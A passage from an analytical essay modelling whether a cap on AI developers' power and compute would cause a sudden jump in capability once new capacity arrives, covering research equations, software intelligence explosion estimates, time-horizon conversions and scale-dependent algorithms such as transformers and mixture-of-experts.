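The proportionality result describes only the growth rate that *A* eventually settles at, so it doesn't show that the time horizon would stop growing as soon as compute does. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore the transition to that rate because compute is growing so fast that *A* gets close to it within months. That reason doesn't apply under a cap, and the transition could last longer than the cap.

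The research equation has a simple solution when *X* is constant. If *A* is 1 when the cap begins, then after *t* years

*A* = (1 + β*gt*)<sup>1/β</sup>

where *g* is the starting growth rate, expressed as the natural logarithm of the yearly multiplier (about 1.10 for a tripling). The table is an illustration that assumes a starting rate of three times a year and tries three values of β. None of its figures come from the paper.

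| Years into the cap | Old trend | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

If β is 1, algorithms are about 3.2 times as efficient after two years, compared with nine times under the old trend. In the third year they improve by 34%, much less than advocates of the overhang argument would extrapolate.

If algorithms were becoming ten times as efficient each year before the cap, and the same growth in experiments produced that progress, then ideas must be getting harder to find more slowly, with β a little under 0.5. Under the cap, algorithms would become about 11 times as efficient in two years instead of 100 times. Roughly half of the expected doublings would still happen, as with the slower starting rate.

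Newer chips would reduce the slowdown. With β and λ both at 1, a developer that replaces the chips that use a quarter of its power each year, as in the earlier example, would reach about 5.2 after three years instead of 4.3.

Adding researchers would help too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker sketch a version of the research equation that combines human labour and experiments, in which labour has a weight of about two-thirds. With their figures, increasing staff 1.6 times a year would sustain algorithmic progress of about 35% a year with no growth in compute. But a developer might not keep hiring at that pace during a shortage, since the same investors usually pay for the chips and the staff.

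A long cap on compute would therefore yield fewer algorithmic improvements than past rates suggest, and research held back by a lack of experiments would speed up again once compute grew.

### Research that needs little compute

All of this depends on experimental compute being the scarce input, and evidence suggests that many useful ideas need very little of it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half of them could still have been developed if every project had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2.

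A power cap at a leading developer would be far looser than Barnett's eight-chip limit. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 times that size. Freezing such a large fleet's size would barely affect individual experiments and would mainly limit how many of them researchers could run at once.

Still, Barnett's count weights every innovation equally, and the half that needed more compute may include the most valuable ones. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the requirements doubled each year, so a fixed fleet would gradually fall behind. Small experiments can also mislead. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

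The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that NanoGPT, a project to train a small language model as fast as possible, has made training 33 times faster through optimisation alone, in 82 successive improvements. It also reports that METR estimated the human effort at roughly 16 hours for each 1% of speedup. At that rate, the whole gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or three years of one person's work. METR considers the estimate very uncertain, and a small model with a fixed target is much easier to optimise than a new frontier system.

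A long shortage might also lead developers to concentrate on methods that work well on small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers have had little reason to search for such methods, because they expected their next run to be bigger. If they did, algorithms would improve faster under the cap than the research equation predicts. But developers could use these gains without new chips, so the gains support premise 2 but leave less of an overhang for premise 3.

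### AI researchers in place of experiments

If AI systems could do the work of very large numbers of human researchers, experimental compute might no longer limit the pace of algorithmic progress. The systems could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and get more out of every chip. The improved AI they produced would be even better at research, which could start a software-only intelligence explosion.

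Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the main objection: AI researchers would soon run out of compute for testing their ideas. Economists would express the objection with a formula in which compute (*K*) and research labour (*L*) together determine the speed of software progress:

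speed = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The number ρ measures how well labour can stand in for compute. When it is negative, the speed of algorithmic progress has a ceiling, however much labour is added. With compute fixed at today's level, the ceiling is 6 times today's speed if ρ is −0.4, 32 times if it is −0.2, and over 1,000 times if it is −0.1. At zero there is no ceiling. A study of American manufacturing supports a value near −0.4, and Forethought gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for estimates from other parts of the economy.

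Forethought expects AI research to lie between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at 32 times today's speed or higher. Its best reason is that the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two in the economic studies, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Those studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that making every researcher as good as the best one would speed up progress about sixfold. The sample is small and the figure is only a guess, but manufacturing data contain no comparable estimate.

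Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a developer can run more experiments on the same chips. But this was also happening when algorithms were improving severalfold a year, so any value of β that fits those years already includes the benefit. Forethought has a stronger reply to the claim that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so developers can run fewer such experiments than they could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not visibly slowed.

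Even a low ceiling would matter less during a shortage than the objection implies. Suppose ρ is −0.4, β is 1 and a developer has unlimited AI research labour from the first day of the cap. Progress would run at six times the normal speed, and algorithms would keep up with the old tripling trend for about two and a half years. With human researchers and fixed compute, they would fall behind immediately. Compute limits would still rule out an explosion in this example.

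The two sides' probability estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought defines an explosion as an increase in effective training compute of at least 100,000 times in under a year without more hardware, and gives it a 10–40% chance. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks, partly because some of the biggest past gains depended on larger training runs, but he puts the chance of software progress on that scale in a year at around 15%.

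### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues use current data to ask whether AI progress could accelerate by itself with human labour and compute held fixed, which is close to the situation under a power cap. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. From past trends they estimate that a given percentage increase in research effort produces about the same percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency, and that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For this feedback loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would have to multiply research effort by about 2.7 again, so each point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

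Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Anthropic engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. If they are right, and if the benefit was close to zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, their productivity rose by about 9% with each point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough.

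An average over 16 points can hide a recent change, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the rate would be 19% a point, above the threshold. If the true gain over all 16 was twofold, the upper end of a METR survey of technical workers, the rate would be about 4%. Two of the researchers who made the calculation called it very loose in a research note for METR (2026). They also wrote that the evidence for each possible bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

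Tests of AI agents on actual optimisation work suggest a weaker feedback loop. METR gave six AI models the NanoGPT task, starting from a version that people had already improved heavily, and allowed each up to $10,000 of computing. The agents found some cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. More AI labour did not make up for the lack of new ideas, at least where people had already found most of the easy ones.

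The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives roughly even odds that algorithms keep improving on fixed hardware. In Tadepalli's account, AI systems must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and each chip must also supply more AI labour on the tasks they can already do. If systems only become more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If they only take on more tasks, the same supply of AI labour has to cover more work.

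Tadepalli calculates how many times the share of tasks and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires both numbers to exceed one. The estimate is 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, where the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this percentage as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

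The result is as uncertain as the efficiency estimate, which depends on the same disputed rates of algorithmic progress. Tadepalli assumes efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4. Cunningham and colleagues also count experimental compute as a research input, and estimate that inputs grow by a factor of about three a year. With that figure, Tadepalli's ratio falls from 1.07 to about 0.84, which implies that progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion.

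During a power cap, AI systems doing research would also compete with experiments for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth would be much harder if total compute were fixed.

If the loop nevertheless became strong enough during a shortage, AI capability would jump before the new power arrived. If software alone increased effective compute 100,000-fold, a later doubling of the hardware would matter little by comparison. The date a new power plant opened would then be a poor guide to when the danger began.

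## What new capacity does to algorithms already in use

Developers use each better algorithm on the chips they already run, so they benefit from it even during a power shortage. This is the main logical objection to the simplest version of the overhang argument.

The equation *E* = *A* × *C* makes the objection exact. Just before the release, effective compute is *A* × *C*. If the release multiplies running compute by a factor *k*, effective compute becomes *A* × *kC*, and the step is the ratio of the two:

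step = (*A* × *kC*) / (*A* × *C*) = *k*

New capacity that doubles running compute also doubles effective compute, whether algorithms became ten times as efficient during the shortage or did not improve at all. Better algorithms raise the level that effective compute reaches, but they do not increase the factor by which new capacity multiplies it.

The cancellation depends on a new method multiplying effective compute by the same factor on a large fleet as on a small one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such a method scale-independent, meaning that if it is equivalent to doubling compute in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, it is also equivalent to doubling compute at 10<sup>25</sup>. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same assumption in its main estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper leaves testing it for future work because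 that would require frontier models trained at very different scales. Premise 3 relies on scale-dependent gains, which would break the cancellation.

Better algorithms make the gain from new capacity larger in absolute terms. If algorithmic efficiency *A* has risen to 9, raising physical compute *C* from 1 to 16 adds 135 units of effective compute, compared with 15 if *A* is still 1. Effective compute grows 16-fold in both cases. That ratio matters more for time horizons, which have lengthened by about the same factor with each doubling of effective training compute. The absolute amount matters more for how many copies of a capable system can run at once.

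### A two-year shortage in numbers

Suppose a developer's compute normally quadruples each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows 12-fold. A shortage holds compute flat for two years, and new capacity then makes up all the missing growth at once. These numbers are illustrative, but the algorithmic rate is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for pre-training, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

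Without a shortage, effective compute would reach 9 × 16 = 144 times its starting level after two years. The table compares this with two shortage scenarios, one in which algorithms keep improving at the old rate and one in which they improve more slowly because researchers have no additional chips for experiments, as in the research equation with β = 1.

| Effective compute | No shortage | Shortage, algorithms keep pace | Shortage, algorithms slow down |
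|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two years later, just before the release | 144 | 9 | 3.2 |
| Just after the release | 144 | 144 | 51 |
| Step | | 16× | 16× |

The step is 16 in both versions because the release adds that much compute. Slower algorithmic progress changes only where the developer ends up. With full progress, the developer returns exactly to the old trend, and with slower progress, it reaches about a third of the trend level. The release doesn't take AI beyond where it would have been without a shortage in either case, because the new capacity would have to exceed the growth that the developer missed.

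A sixteenfold increase in computing capacity would be very large for a leading developer. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and would need about 30, roughly the power required by all the AI chips sold worldwide up to that date. With chips two years newer, it would need about 16 gigawatts, if energy efficiency keeps improving 40% a year. A small developer could get a comparable increase by leasing one large site.

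When new capacity arrives, the largest training run can grow by a different factor than the whole fleet. If a developer triples the share of its chips devoted to that run during the shortage and returns to the old share afterwards, an increase of about fifteenfold in the fleet makes the run only about five times larger.

### Measuring the jump in years

How significant a factor of 16 is depends on how fast the field was already moving. AI Impacts, which has searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, converts each one into years of progress at the previous rate. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

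For quantities that grow by a steady percentage, the calculation uses logarithms. Just before the release no time has passed since the last observation, so there is nothing to subtract:

discontinuity in years = ln *k* / ln *g*

Here *g* is the factor by which effective compute grew each year on the earlier trend. In the example, *k* is 16 and *g* is 12, so the discontinuity is about 1.1 years. If the release exactly makes up for the missed growth, the discontinuity equals the length of the shortage multiplied by hardware's share of earlier progress. In the example, that is 56% of two years, or about 1.1 years. If algorithms had been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the hardware share would be 38% and the discontinuity about nine months.

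Measured against pre-shortage progress, a release that only restores the old trend therefore cannot produce a discontinuity longer than the shortage. The discontinuity is longer when measured against the slower progress of the shortage years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year during the shortage, it equals about 2.5 years of progress at that pace. If they slowed down, it equals about 4.8 years at the average pace of the two capped years. The table shows how these results change with the size of the release.

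| Rise in compute | Years of pre-shortage progress | Years at the capped pace, algorithms keeping pace | Years at the capped pace, algorithms slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2× | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4× | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 16× | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

AI Impacts has no fixed rule for choosing between such baselines. Its researchers judge which stretch of history forms the current trend and generally use the average rate between its first and last points. If they treated the five years before the shortage and the two capped years as one trend, the 16-fold step would count as about 1.3 years.

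The size of a discontinuity also depends on the date of the last observation, because AI Impacts subtracts the time since then. It explicitly does not treat it as a discontinuity when a hundred years pass without progress and all the expected progress then arrives at once. An observer who measured AI only at the start of the shortage and after the release would find 144-fold growth in two years, as predicted, and no discontinuity. If algorithmic progress had slowed, the same observer would find AI about five months behind schedule.

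Forecasters can compare AI after the release with the old trend to see whether it has got further than expected. If the release only fills the gap, it has not. Compared with the eve of the release, however, people living through it would experience more than a year of progress at once, perhaps after they had become used to a slower pace.

None of the jumps in the table would meet the threshold in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which calls a discontinuity "moderate" if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. The investigation covered 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and 20 of them had a discontinuity of at least ten years. For a technology that improves 12-fold a year, a ten-year jump would be a 62-billion-fold increase in effective compute, which no power plant could deliver. The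 threshold suits slowly improving technologies, so a one-year jump in AI could fall short of it and still be harmful.

### The research burst after the release

New capacity also gives researchers more chips for experiments, so algorithms improve faster after the release. These gains add to the initial jump, but they arrive over months rather than all at once.

The size of the speedup depends on λ, the exponent on experimental compute in the research equation. With β = 1, λ must be ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79, for algorithms to improve threefold a year while experimental compute grows fourfold a year. A 16-fold rise in experimental compute then raises the absolute rate of improvement by 16<sup>0.79</sup>, or ninefold. In percentage terms, algorithms improve about 2.8 times as fast just after the release as they did before the shortage, and this advantage fades as *A* rises.

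The table follows algorithmic efficiency from the release onwards, assuming that compute immediately returns to its old path and keeps quadrupling each year.

| Months after the release | *A* with no shortage | *A* after the shortage | Share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 6 | 15.6 | 9.8 | 63% |
| 12 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 79% |
| 24 | 81.0 | 75.2 | 93% |

The gap between the two paths stays at 5.8. When β is 1, the speed of research depends only on current experimental compute, so once compute is back on its path, *A* rises by the same amount each month as it would have without a shortage. The developer never recovers the lost research, but the loss shrinks relative to *A* because *A* is growing so fast.

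In this example, effective compute rises about 420-fold from just before the release to one year after it. That equals about 2.4 years of progress at the pre-shortage rate, compared with one year's worth if there had been no shortage. Of the roughly 1.4 additional years, the step accounts for 1.1 and the research burst for only about 0.3. A year after the release, the developer is about five weeks behind where it would have been without the shortage.

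The burst is smaller if research responds less strongly to compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses an illustrative exponent of 0.5, so four times as much research compute doubles the speed of research. A 16-fold rise would then quadruple the speed instead of raising it ninefold. Matching the same growth before the shortage with that exponent requires a β of about 0.63. Algorithms would be at 44% of trend at the release and 70% a year later. They would lose less during the shortage and recover more slowly.

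The burst could be smaller still if developers have too few people to think of experiments for the new chips. When the research equation includes human labour, the estimates in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and a β of 1 give an exponent of about 0.31 on experimental compute. Sixteen times as many chips would then make research only about 2.4 times as fast.

Barnett gives another reason to expect a modest burst. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and he notes that even doubling a limit would make relatively little difference. If a shortage barely slows research, research will speed up only a little when the shortage ends. The developer would then be close to the middle column of the first table, with a higher level and almost no burst.

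A developer could also avoid the burst and keep research at its shortage pace by using only a sixteenth of its enlarged experimental fleet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses this kind of saving in its main policy. In its scenario, full-speed research takes half of a developer's compute, and compute quadruples each year. A developer that starts a year late can therefore follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute and use the rest for safety research. Commercial competition would push developers toward the burst.

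### Capabilities that appear at a threshold

A smooth increase in effective compute could still suddenly change what AI systems can do if some abilities appear only above a certain level of compute. Increases that stay below that level may make no difference to those abilities.

Thresholds do not change the step in effective compute, but they affect how many new abilities arrive together. In the version with slower algorithms, effective compute goes from 3.2 to 51 at the release. Developers cross every threshold in that range at once, whereas on the old trend they would have crossed them one after another over about 13 months.

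*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers thresholds the most compelling conceptual argument for sudden progress. For example, reaching a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock qualitatively different abilities all at once. The paper still expects the effect to be minimal, because other technologies also have thresholds and rarely progress suddenly. It also reports that previous studies found significant jumps in AI performance on particular tasks, but that general capabilities tend not to show large, sudden jumps. These findings are good evidence about AI developed with steadily growing inputs, but weaker evidence about a sudden 16-fold increase in compute, which has no recorded precedent.

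AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similarly sceptical conclusion, but a power shortage would weaken part of its reasoning. It argues that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it, so a jump would require the opportunity to add hardware to appear suddenly. AI Impacts knew of no particular reason to expect that, but the end of a power cap would be such a reason.

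Another of its arguments is economic. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to almost a hundred times more to reach that speed. The finished gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so buyers would see no great jump in value for money. This smoothing works only if spending more leads to more progress. Under a power cap, a developer close to a valuable threshold may be unable to buy more running compute at any reasonable price. It can still move chips from serving customers to training, which would carry it over the nearest thresholds before the release.

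### More AI researchers on the new chips

A release would also let a developer run more copies of its existing models without waiting to train a new one. If some of those models can do research, the new chips would add research labour as well as computing power for experiments.

The number of copies could be large because training takes much more compute than running a single copy. The blog Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation from Davidson's takeoff framework. In it, a developer trains an AI that matches human professionals, using 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP over four months, or about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a second. If the developer then runs the AI on a tenth of those chips, and each copy needs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP a second, about 100 million copies can run at once. The inputs are guesses, and no such system exists.

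Copying alone would not create a jump, however. AI Impacts points out that almost every software product is easy to copy, and that a new version normally replaces a slightly worse one already running on many machines. A developer coming out of a shortage would likewise already be running its latest model on its old chips. Sixteen times as many chips would let it run 16 times as many copies, which is a large increase but much smaller than going from no copies to millions.

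The effect on research depends on whether labour or compute is scarcer. Forethought's formula for the speed of software progress combines the two and can give a rough estimate. It includes a parameter, ρ, for how easily one can substitute for the other. If labour and compute are in balance just before the release, and compute then rises 16-fold while labour stays the same, research becomes about 2.8 times as fast with ρ at −0.4 and 3.3 times as fast with ρ at −0.2. If AI researchers running on the new chips also raise labour 16-fold, research becomes 16 times as fast for any value of ρ. The formula leaves out duplicated effort, which would lower all of these figures. The burst could still be several times larger if AI systems had learned to do most research tasks during the shortage.

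Developers could also use the new capacity for better researchers instead of more of them. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that once AI systems match top human experts, a tenfold rise in effective compute would bring three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and more able by about 1.2 standard deviations of the human range in a profession. By the same scaling, a 16-fold rise would bring almost four times as many copies, each about 30% faster and 1.4 standard deviations more able.

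Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep advanced AI under control, presents these figures as speculative. It based the ability estimate partly on exam results, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. It made that estimate for gains from software, whereas a release would supply hardware. Redwood estimates that effective compute rises about 15-fold in a normal year, which is close to the 12-fold rate in the example. At 15-fold a year, a 16-fold step equals almost exactly one year of growth.

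### From effective compute to time horizons

Converting these multiples into time horizons requires an elasticity, the exponent that links a rise in effective compute to a rise in the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold a year. If effective compute grows 12-fold over the same year, the elasticity is ln 3.3 / ln 12, or about 0.48. If the horizon instead doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year, and the elasticity is about 0.84 with the same growth in compute.

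A 16-fold step then multiplies the time horizon by 16<sup>0.48</sup>, or roughly four, at the lower rate and by 16<sup>0.84</sup>, or roughly ten, at the higher rate. The table applies both rates to a developer whose best model at the start of the shortage has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR can measure reliably. It assumes that algorithmic progress slows during the shortage, as in the last column of the first table.

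| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the shortage | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Two years later, just before the release | 28 hours | 42 hours |
| Just after the release | 105 hours | 430 hours |
| Two years later, with no shortage | 172 hours | 1,024 hours |

A working month is about 167 hours. The release takes AI from tasks that need most of a week to tasks that need two or three weeks in the slower case, and from about one week to two and a half months in the faster one. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, with progress accelerating from there. A developer's AI could stay near the bottom of the tens-of-hours range for most of the shortage, then move beyond it at the release.

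The calculation assumes that the developer trains a model with 16 times the compute immediately, although a large training run takes months and power may arrive in stages. It also assumes that *F*, the function linking effective training compute to the time horizon, stays a power law. With the elasticity of about 0.45 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the time horizon would grow 3.5-fold, close to the lower estimate here. The paper also fits a version in which the elasticity falls as training runs grow, which matches its data slightly better. In that version, 16 times the compute would lengthen the time horizon less than fourfold.

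The tenfold figure is the less certain of the two. It assumes that a 12-fold annual rise in effective compute explains all of the faster trend, but the horizon could be doubling every four months because some other input sped up. If algorithms were improving tenfold a year, effective compute would be growing 40-fold, the elasticity would fall to 0.56, and the step would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 4.8 instead of ten. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also notes that models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 use more compute while they work on a task. Some of the past growth in time horizons therefore came from longer thinking, not larger training runs. Developers could also use new capacity for longer thinking, and could do so within days with models they had already trained.

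## Algorithms whose advantage grows with compute

New capacity raises effective compute by more than the increase in hardware only if some of a developer's methods work better in larger training runs. Researchers look for such methods by comparing how much compute an old and a new method need to reach the same result. The ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to reach a certain accuracy and the new one needs 10<sup>20</sup>, the gain is three.

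An algorithm's gain can vary with the amount of compute. Epoch AI explains this with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, on which each method is roughly a straight line. A new method with a constant gain shifts the line to the left without changing its slope, while one whose gain grows with compute makes the line steeper. The steeper line can also start lower, so a method may do worse than its predecessor in small runs and much better in large ones.

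The advantage of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, probably grows with compute. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare every token with all the earlier ones in parallel. The computation this requires grows with the square of the length of the text. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that this overhead makes transformers impractical with little compute, but that the benefit of parallel processing outweighs it once a developer has many chips.

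### The transformer and the LSTM

Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first ran ablations, changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed loss (the model's error in predicting the next token).

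Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including replacing the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenization and one further architecture change raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. With a target loss 3.4 above the lowest achievable value, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9. With a stricter target of 2.5 above it, the gain was 29. The fitted curves imply that the transformer used about 27 times as much compute to meet the stricter target. Extending the curves to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77, somewhat above the 60 that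 Ho and colleagues attribute to the same transition.

Later improvements to the transformer did not behave like this. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes made after 2017, the slope hardly moved.

They used calculation instead of training to identify one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 rule, named after the researcher Jared Kaplan, put most additional compute into model size. A 2022 rule called Chinchilla increases size and text in equal proportion. The two perform about equally well in the range that Kaplan's team tested, but Chinchilla's advantage grows in larger runs and reaches a factor of about 3.7 at the compute levels of 2023.

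At those levels, the reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the logarithm of the total gain.

The 88% depends on a very long extrapolation, from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to training runs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI criticized an earlier version of the study for the same reason, since it extended its curves by five orders of magnitude. Making the difference between the two slopes a quarter smaller or larger puts the total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM's slope is the less reliable measurement, because researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time scaling LSTMs.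 Better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study also leaves out post-training, the source of much recent progress. Its finding that scale-dependent changes dominate holds across the variations the researchers tried, which makes it more reliable than the totals.

### Gains that shrink in larger models

Sanderson and colleagues tested individual methods on two scaled-down versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps a new method needed to match the baseline's final loss. The gain is the baseline's step count divided by the new method's, so a value below one means the method made training less efficient.

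| Method | What it does | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps signals inside the network in a stable range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the position of each token | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Fits the calculation to a GPU's memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three combined | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Reduces the memory that attention needs | 0.67 | 0.93 |
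| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They call the first three methods compute-independent and the last two compute-dependent. Both compute-dependent methods improved with model size, but only from harmful to roughly neutral, and the researchers lacked the resources to train models large enough to show whether either would pull ahead. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiments used only two model sizes and stopped training after about a twelfth of the steps needed for convergence, so they are weak evidence that any method's advantage grows or shrinks with size.

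Better training data may also help less at larger scales. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with each year's publicly known design and each year's public text collection from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12 and better designs a gain of 3.7. They suspect the data gain would be smaller in large models, because a small model has little capacity and benefits more from carefully chosen text. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, any filtering of the data makes a model worse.

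During a power shortage, a developer might perfect methods that suit its current scale, then find that some of them help less on a larger fleet. Those methods would reduce the jump in capability when new capacity arrives.

### How a growing gain enlarges the step

Let *h*(*C*) be the compute-equivalent gain of a new method at the compute *C* that the new method uses. A training run with the new method then has an effective compute of *h*(*C*) × *C*, measured in units of the old method. If the release multiplies compute by *k*, the step is

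step = *k* × *h*(*kC*) / *h*(*C*)

If *h* is constant, the ratio cancels and the step is *k*, as before. If *h* grows in proportion to *C*<sup>δ</sup>, then

step = *k*<sup>1+δ</sup>

The exponent δ measures how strongly the gain depends on scale. With a δ of 0.2, a 16-fold increase in compute raises the method's gain by a factor of 1.7, so the step is about 28 instead of 16. With a δ of −0.1, which might describe a method that loses value at scale, the step is only 12. The extreme formula min(*A*, *C*) × *C* corresponds to a δ of 1 until compute catches up with the algorithms.

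The study of transformers and LSTMs gives a rough idea of realistic values of δ. As compute *C* grows, the part of the loss that a model can still remove falls in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for transformers and *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for LSTMs. The ratio of the exponents is 1.39, which makes δ about 0.39. A 16-fold increase in compute would then produce a step of about 47. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain in terms of the old method's compute, which gives a smaller exponent of 0.28. Defining it in terms of the new method's compute fits a release better, because the developer would run the new method on the new chips.

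If existing methods become more valuable as compute grows, some of the past improvement that forecasters credit to new algorithms came from larger training runs, and it would stop when compute stopped growing. The table uses the earlier illustrative developer, whose compute normally quadruples each year while its algorithms become three times as efficient. It assumes that research does not slow during a two-year cap and that the release restores all the missing compute.

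| δ | Yearly algorithmic gain under the cap | Effective compute before the release | Step | Effective compute after the release | Step in years of pre-shortage progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0× | 9 | 16× | 144 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.3× | 5.2 | 28× | 144 | 1.3 |
| 0.39 | 1.7× | 3.1 | 47× | 144 | 1.5 |

The developer reaches the same level in every row. With a higher δ, it makes less progress during the shortage and more at the end.

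These steps are measured relative to an old method, so their size depends on which method is chosen. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers of increasing size. The measured algorithmic gain grows about 63% a year against an LSTM baseline but not at all against an otherwise similar transformer. The same problem affects forecasts of time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used transformers to measure how time horizons lengthen with compute, so their slope already includes whatever advantage transformers gain from scale. Applying that slope to a step of 47 instead of 16 would count the advantage twice.

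A release would therefore exceed forecasts based on today's scaling trends only if developers used the shortage to adopt methods that scale better than current ones.

### Recent methods that may scale better

The best-studied candidate is the mixture-of-experts model. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and activates only a few of them for each token, so it can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They found that the gain over dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, grows with training compute.

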